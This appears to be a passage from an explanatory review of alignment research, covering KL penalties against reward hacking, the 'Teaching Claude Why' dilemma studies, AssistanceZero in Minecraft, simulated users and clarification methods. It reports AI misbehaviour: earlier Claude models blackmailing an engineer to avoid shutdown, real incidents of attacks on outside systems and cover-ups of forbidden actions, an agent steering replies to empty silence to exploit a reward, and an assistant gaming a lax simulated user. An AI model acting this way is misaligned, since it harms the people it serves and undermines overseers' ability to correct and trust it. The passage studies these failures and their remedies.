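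The smaller budget was not enough to make every reply empty, but the agent used nearly all of it to steer the conversation toward empty replies, with moderate success. If a fixed pattern uses 10 nats, the base model would produce it in about one conversation in 22,000 (e¹⁰). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The agent was therefore probably further from the people who wrote the training text than from the base model that imitates them.

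Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the teacher with less reward training:

| Comparison | First teacher judged better | First teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

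The effect was no weaker in longer conversations, although the same budget had to cover more tokens. With a budget of 10 nats, empty messages were about as frequent as in shorter conversations, and with 20 nats they were more frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can steer an imitative model into simple behaviour while incurring little penalty, so the penalty doesn't prevent this. It doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising policies are simple in general, since silence is simple regardless of the reward. The reward was also deliberately poor. A better one would give the agent less to exploit, though developers use the penalty because they don't fully trust the reward function.

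### Staying close to a cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary predictor with the imitator that asks for help. As long as the true demonstrator is among its plausible models, that imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. It follows that

KL(π ‖ cautious imitator) ≥ KL(π ‖ demonstrator),

so an agent that stays within its budget for the imitator also stays within that budget for the person.

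When two equally probable models disagreed about the stairs, the ordinary Bayesian imitator still went down 2.5% of the time. An agent penalized for departing from that imitator can therefore go down for a penalty of log 40, or 3.7 nats. The penalty is infinite if the agent is compared with the cautious imitator instead, because that imitator never goes down on its own. Cohen and colleagues call the new rule "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

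Sometimes no policy will fit the budget, because the plausible models differ so much that the minimums are all tiny. The agent then has to decline to act and ask a person. The rule may also exclude good but unusual plans, such as a way to cure malaria that might need steps no researcher would take. Cohen and colleagues expect decently superhuman performance from their method, but accept that it will achieve less than an unrestricted agent could.

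Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator in practice, and that is still the larger obstacle. In 2024, nobody had trained a leading language model on a similar principle, so Cohen and colleagues could test the failure of the ordinary penalty but not their remedy.

### Does imitated good conduct carry over?

The penalty is of little use if the imitative model itself behaves badly in new situations. Developers can show a model examples of good conduct, but not for every situation, so its behavior in the others depends largely on what it learns from those examples.

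Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this with fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it then took the unethical option:

| Training examples | Size in tokens | Rate of misconduct |
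|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the second row showed an assistant resisting a temptation very similar to those in the test, yet the rate fell by only a third. Examples that also explained the choice reduced it much more. The advice examples worked about as well as the largest set with 1/28 of the data, even though they show the user facing the dilemma and the model only discussing it. The quality of the answers also mattered a lot. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's statement of its values, the rate rose to 19%.

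Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test didn't improve results in separate automated audits, whereas the model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on test-like dilemmas, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because the test then no longer reveals the problem, most of which remains.

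One likely reason is that an action alone doesn't show which principle it follows. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before showing them examples of behaviour. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a test in which two models learned the same preferences between cheeses, after reading documents that gave different reasons for them. The model whose documents cited pro-American values then leaned towards pro-American positions on policy, while the one whose documents cited affordability preferred accessible products in art and fashion. In the main safety experiment, the extra documents reduced misconduct from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in another. The method hasn't yet been tested under the stronger pressure of reinforcement learning.

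When the examples don't clearly show what to do, a model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues think that earlier Claude models treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction often would. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Training on documents about the company's statement of values and on stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In smaller models, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

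Rewarding good conduct in some situations can also improve a model's conduct in others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations than a model given the same amount of ordinary training, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. When the added conversations were only about health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations in other areas, including tests of deception and of cheating in code.

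In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team in December, Lindsey (2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions real incidents, including attacks on outside computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

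These findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues chose to write about methods that had generalised unusually well, so their results show only that good conduct can carry over, not that it usually does. The weak effect of their first set of examples fits Lindsey's description. Most of the positive evidence comes from tests, and Kaplan cautions that newer models are more aware of being evaluated, which makes good scores harder to interpret.

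Training on good examples also doesn't fix a bad reward. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning tasks encourage cheating. They say developers still need a way to make the rewards consistent with the values they teach the model.

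## Assistance games against imitation in Minecraft

Developers could also train an assistant by having it play an assistance game with a simulated human whose goal it can't see. Until recently, researchers had done this only in small games with at most about ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tried it in Minecraft, a computer game where players build with blocks, and compared the resulting assistant with ones that learned the same task by imitation.

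### A house that only one player can see

The game takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The human sees the plan of a house as a transparent blueprint laid over the grid. The assistant sees the grid and everything the human does, but not the plan, and the two can't talk. At each step a player can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. That makes over 20,000 different actions, though most are impossible at any given moment.

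The plans come from a collection of houses that people built as they liked. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but houses have a regular structure, so a few blocks can reveal a lot about the rest. The assistant needs to know very little about the plan to dig out a foundation the human has outlined, but much more to add the final decorations. The researchers set some houses aside for testing, so an assistant couldn't succeed by memorising the ones it had practised on.

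Both players earn 1 point when either places or breaks a block correctly, and lose 1 point when either does so incorrectly. The reward is the reduction in the number of steps still needed to finish the house, so placing a block and breaking it again earns nothing overall. This prevents the players from collecting reward as the vacuum robot did, by dumping dirt and cleaning it up again.

### Too many houses for an exact solution

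The fastest exact method for assistance games came from Malik and colleagues. It solved a cooking game with three ingredients in five seconds, while the older method hadn't finished after two hours. But it calculates a separate value for every possible goal, which is easy for the game's six recipes but impossible for the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses in Minecraft.

Malik and colleagues also applied their shortcut to *Monte Carlo tree search*, which samples possible futures instead of working through all of them. In a game with four recipes and four ingredients, where a perfect team would score 1, their version scored 0.63 after 30,000 samples and the ordinary version scored 0.43. One of the games they solved had about ten billion states, but the number of recipes stayed small because the search keeps separate estimates of the human's best actions for each recipe.

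### Why trial and error produced an idle assistant

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that makes a policy choose an action more often if it led to more reward than expected. Policies trained with PPO easily learned to build a house when given its plan, but built almost nothing when the plan was hidden.

If a block has probability p of being correct, placing it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so building is worthwhile only if p is above one half. An untrained assistant places blocks more or less at random. If one in ten is correct, each block loses 0.8 points on average, while doing nothing loses none. The easiest thing for the assistant to learn early on is therefore to stop building, and once it stops, it gets little evidence about which guesses would have been right.

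The reward is also very noisy, because it depends on the human's actions as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about the plan sometimes loses a point. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO fails because it has to learn to predict the house and to act on its predictions at the same time, from this reward alone.

They got slightly better results by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and adding a training signal for choosing the right block type. But they warn that rewarding only the assistant's own work could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

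### Predicting first, then planning

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. To search ahead, AlphaZero needs to know what follows from each move and what it is worth. A Minecraft assistant knows neither, because both depend on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero's network therefore makes two extra predictions. From everything that has happened so far, it estimates:

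- which action the assistant should take,
- how much reward is still to come,
- which type of block belongs in each cell,
- what the human will do next.

To choose an action, the program simulates what might follow. It picks a promising action for the assistant, draws a human action from the predicted probabilities, updates the grid and estimates the reward. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before, then uses the network's estimate of the remaining reward. During training, it runs 100 of these simulations per decision, trying actions more often if they have led to higher total reward. The network then learns to choose the actions that the search favoured.

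The block predictions serve as the assistant's belief about the goal. The network gives a probability for each block type in each cell, or 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 numbers, rather than a probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. These numbers are enough to estimate the reward, because whether a block is correct depends only on the plan for its own cell. If the network gives brick an 80% probability in a cell, placing brick there is worth 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 points on average.

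The network learns these predictions by supervised learning, since the training program has the plan and can compare the network's guesses with it. The predictions that score best in this training are the ones Bayes' rule would give, provided the human behaves like the simulated one, although the assistant never applies the rule explicitly.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with a simulated human on 1,000 houses they hadn't seen in training:

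| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| PPO, standard version | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

With AssistanceZero, the pair finished more of the house and the human did about a fifth less work. Also training PPO to predict the house didn't produce the best version of PPO, so prediction apparently has to be combined with planning. A version of AssistanceZero without memory contributed nothing, since a single look at the grid doesn't show how the human has been building.

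Turning the search off during the tests made no difference. The network had already learned to choose good actions without it, so AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation when it acts.

### A simulated human made partly by imitation

AssistanceZero needs a simulated human to train with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight ways of making one. Two of the models learned by reinforcement learning to build a house as well as possible from a plan they could see. One of these, trained with PPO, approximates the Boltzmann-rational human of standard IRL. Three others were behavioural clones of real players. To train them, the researchers recorded 18 sessions with five people. The person built alone in half of the sessions and had help in the other half from an experienced player who couldn't see the plan.

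The last three models used piKL, which combines a clone with tree search. The search looks for actions that earn reward, but starts from those to which the clone assigns high probability. This is approximately the same as maximising reward minus a KL penalty for departing from the clone. Developers use the same trade-off to train language models, but here the purpose is to imitate people better.

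The table compares four of the models with real people. The second column shows the probability that each model typically gave to the action a person took when building alone, calculated from the researchers' measure of prediction error.

| Model of the human | Probability given to the person's action | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0.0005% | 99% | 100% |
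| Reinforcement learning (AlphaZero) | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 15% | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with search (piKL) | 14% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | | 80% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models build much faster than people and predict their actions very badly. The clone predicts individual actions best but builds too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to small errors that accumulate, as in the analysis by Ross and colleagues. Adding search corrects most of this and barely reduces the clone's predictive accuracy.

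The researchers then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the two reward-maximising models produced the worst. An assistant trained only with a nearly perfect builder may treat a real person's misplaced block as part of the plan and build more of the same.

The best assistance-game assistant therefore depends on imitation. The clone helps predict what people do, and the assistant uses those predictions to work out what they want. If the clone has picked up a habit that most people don't share, the assistant may misread what most people want. The data came from only five people, so a test with new people was important.

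### The same task by imitation alone

For the comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues copied the first two stages of training a language model. In the pretraining stage, a network learned to predict the builder's next action from 10,000 simulated sessions, without seeing the plan. Like a code-completion tool, the resulting assistant does what the person was probably about to do, and mostly does nothing when unsure.

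In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained this network to copy the experienced player who had helped in half of the recorded sessions. They tried 540 combinations of training settings and kept the best. All the assistants then worked with the piKL human:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
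| None | 90.0% | 245 | |
| Pretraining | 89.8% | 240 | 2% |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26% |

AssistanceZero reduced the human's work by 27%, while the imitators reduced it by about 2%. The pretrained assistant failed partly because it learned to predict the builder's actions instead of complementing them. If someone is building a wall from left to right, placing the next block saves them one action, but starting on the opposite wall may save them many.

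The fine-tuned assistant had examples of how to help, but from only nine sessions. AssistanceZero practised for about eight million steps, and its training program could check its predictions against the true plan. More expert sessions would probably have helped the fine-tuned assistant. AssistanceZero's network learns by copying the search's choices and still works when the search is turned off, so a network of this kind can learn to assist by imitation if it has enough good examples. The practical advantage of the assistance game is that the search generates those examples, whereas collecting thousands of sessions with skilled human assistants would be expensive.

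Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare AssistanceZero with RLHF, partly because people would find it hard to judge single actions. Usually more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and it is difficult to say whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. They also argue that in language models, fine-tuning alone often performs nearly as well as full RLHF. Even so, their experiment shows that AssistanceZero has an advantage only over imitation.

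### Sixteen people and an expert

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with 16 human participants. Each participant built the same house five times, first alone for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned imitator, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player who couldn't see the plan. People get faster when they rebuild a house, so the researchers varied the order of the conditions. The participants didn't know which assistant they were working with.

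They rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned imitator | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

The participants also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Its rating was well above the imitator's but clearly below the human expert's.

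AssistanceZero's responses to corrections particularly impressed participants. In one case, it built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the rest itself. A pure imitator can only learn such a response from its demonstrations, while an assistant that has inferred a goal can treat the broken block as evidence about the whole wall.

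The study is small, and the task suits an assistance game unusually well. The person knows the exact goal, it doesn't change, and a single score describes it correctly. A wrong block takes only one action to remove, so the study provides little evidence about how such an assistant would behave when its mistakes can't be undone.

### From building to conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. Messages would replace blocks, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, perhaps after further training on real conversations, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. In programming, the goal could be a set of tests, some hidden from the simulated user.

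They expect such an assistant to ask more questions, because it would begin without knowing the task and its reward would depend on the whole conversation. They also expect it to deceive less, because an assistant that tricked the simulated user into approving a faulty program would still score badly if the judge, who knows the task, noticed the fault. This protection depends on the accuracy of the judge or the hidden tests, so the assistant could still learn to exploit their mistakes.

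The simulated user can be just as serious a problem. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used a similar setup, in which the judges saw the user's intention but the assistant didn't. They trained copies of a small language model with different simulated users. Some were language models instructed to play a person, and another had learned to imitate the users in a large collection of real conversations.

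The judges' scores, out of 100, show how well the assistants coped with different users:

| Assistant | Tested with a role-playing user | Tested with the imitation of real users |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with the imitation of real users | 88.7 | 82.5 |

The two assistants seem equally good when tested only with the role-playing user. Suh and colleagues then had 283 people work on writing tasks with pairs of assistants and choose the better answer at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 51% of its comparisons with the original model, which is no better than chance. The one trained with the imitation of real users won 58%.

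Using a larger model to imitate real users significantly improved the assistant, but using a more capable language model to role-play the user did not. This agrees with the Minecraft results, where the most capable builders were the worst models of people. Models playing users tend to be cooperative and well organised, while real users leave things out and express themselves ambiguously.

An assistant can also learn to exploit an overly helpful user. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a simulated user that revealed the next part of its goal in response to any vague question. The assistant soon learned to keep asking whether the user had any more information to provide. The remedy was to train it with a stricter simulated user. Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal gives an assistant a reason to ask questions, but it will learn to ask good ones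 only if the simulated user rewards them.

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) also trains an assistant with a simulated user. If a request is ambiguous, the assistant can ask what the user means, or it can answer several interpretations and let the user pick the relevant part.

### Deciding whether to ask

A later method applies assistance games to language without training the assistant. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier solution methods, including AssistanceZero, can't handle goals and actions expressed in ordinary language. Its system, REVOIR, has a language model list a few things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much better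 it could act after hearing them. It asks a question only if the expected improvement is worth the user's effort.

Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The right response is worth 1 point, the wrong one is worth nothing, and a question or correction costs the user 0.1 points. If the assistant has only one chance to respond, acting at once is worth 0.6 and asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so it should ask. If the user can correct a wrong response, acting at once is worth

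0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96,

so it should act. REVOIR made this adjustment in tests with ambiguous questions. When the simulated user could correct its answers, it asked less and needed fewer questions and corrections in total. With the same language model, every other method needed more of them.

In a simulated household where the assistant prepared meals, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained to ask useful questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions when they had more time to reason, apparently because they used the time to improve their answers rather than to check whether they had understood the request.

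REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only because of the next one. In the household task, it also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it only with simulated users, and the results of Suh and colleagues are a good reason to check whether its advantage holds with real users.

### What an efficient method can guarantee

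None of these experiments shows how close an assistant comes to the best possible performance. AssistanceZero searches for a good response to one fixed model of the human, but the best result in an assistance game may require the human to behave differently too. The guarantee of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues covers both players together. It applies only to their simpler repeated game, where each player takes one action per round.

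It uses a form of *regret* that compares what the two earned with what they could have earned using the best fixed pair of policies, chosen after all the preferences are known. Suppose that this pair would have earned 800 points over 1,000 rounds. The guaranteed share of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, is then 506 points. If the learners earned 480, their regret relative to that share is 26 points. The theorem limits how fast this regret can grow. With 16 times as many rounds, the limit is only about eight times as high, so the limit per round is halved.

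The 63% comes from the difficulty of choosing a good code. Suppose the remote control of a vacuum robot has two buttons, and the owner has ten equally common wishes. The robot can link only one cleaning programme to each button, so it needs the two programmes that together satisfy the most wishes:

| Programme | Wishes it satisfies |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| B | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 |

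The best choice is A and B, which together satisfy all ten wishes. A natural method is to start with the programme that satisfies the most wishes and then add the one that satisfies the most of those remaining, but this picks C first, and A or B then adds only two wishes, for a total of eight. With two buttons the robot could check every pair, but with 50 buttons and 1,000 programmes there are about 10⁸⁵ combinations, too many to check.

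The step-by-step method still satisfies at least 63% of the best possible number of wishes. With k buttons, some programme always closes at least 1/k of the gap between the wishes satisfied so far and the best possible number. After k choices, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best possible number, which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues need a more elaborate algorithm, because in their game the human's action can also affect the reward and the preferences arrive one at a time. Their algorithm relies on the same kind of diminishing returns, since each new response adds less when the others already cover most preferences.

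The proof that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP uses a 1998 result by Uriel Feige. In the remote control example, it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where some choice of k programmes satisfies every wish from cases where no choice satisfies more than slightly over 63%. A learning algorithm with a better guarantee could distinguish them by playing the corresponding assistance game for long enough, because its average score would show which case it was in.

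This limits what an algorithm can guarantee for every possible game. Assistants in practice may get more than 63% of the best reward, since houses and everyday requests aren't designed to be as hard as possible. AssistanceZero might do better or worse than 63% in Minecraft, but we can't tell which because nobody has calculated the best possible score.

The guarantee is also far from applying to Minecraft. The algorithms' running time grows with the number of possible preferences, which rules out a game with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Even without that problem, the limit on regret would be too loose to be useful. If each player has 20,000 actions, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the limit on regret per round falls below the largest possible reward only after about 10³⁴ rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave longer tasks with one fixed preference, such as building a house, to future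 work.

Their proof also requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before the game starts. With ten possible preferences and nine signals, an opponent who could choose each preference after seeing the play so far could limit the two learners to a 50% success rate, even though some fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have succeeded at least 90% of the time. The guaranteed share of that 90% comes to 57%, so the guarantee fails. The theorem also doesn't cover someone like Bob, whose preferences change in response to what a system shows him, even though he isn't trying to defeat the assistant.
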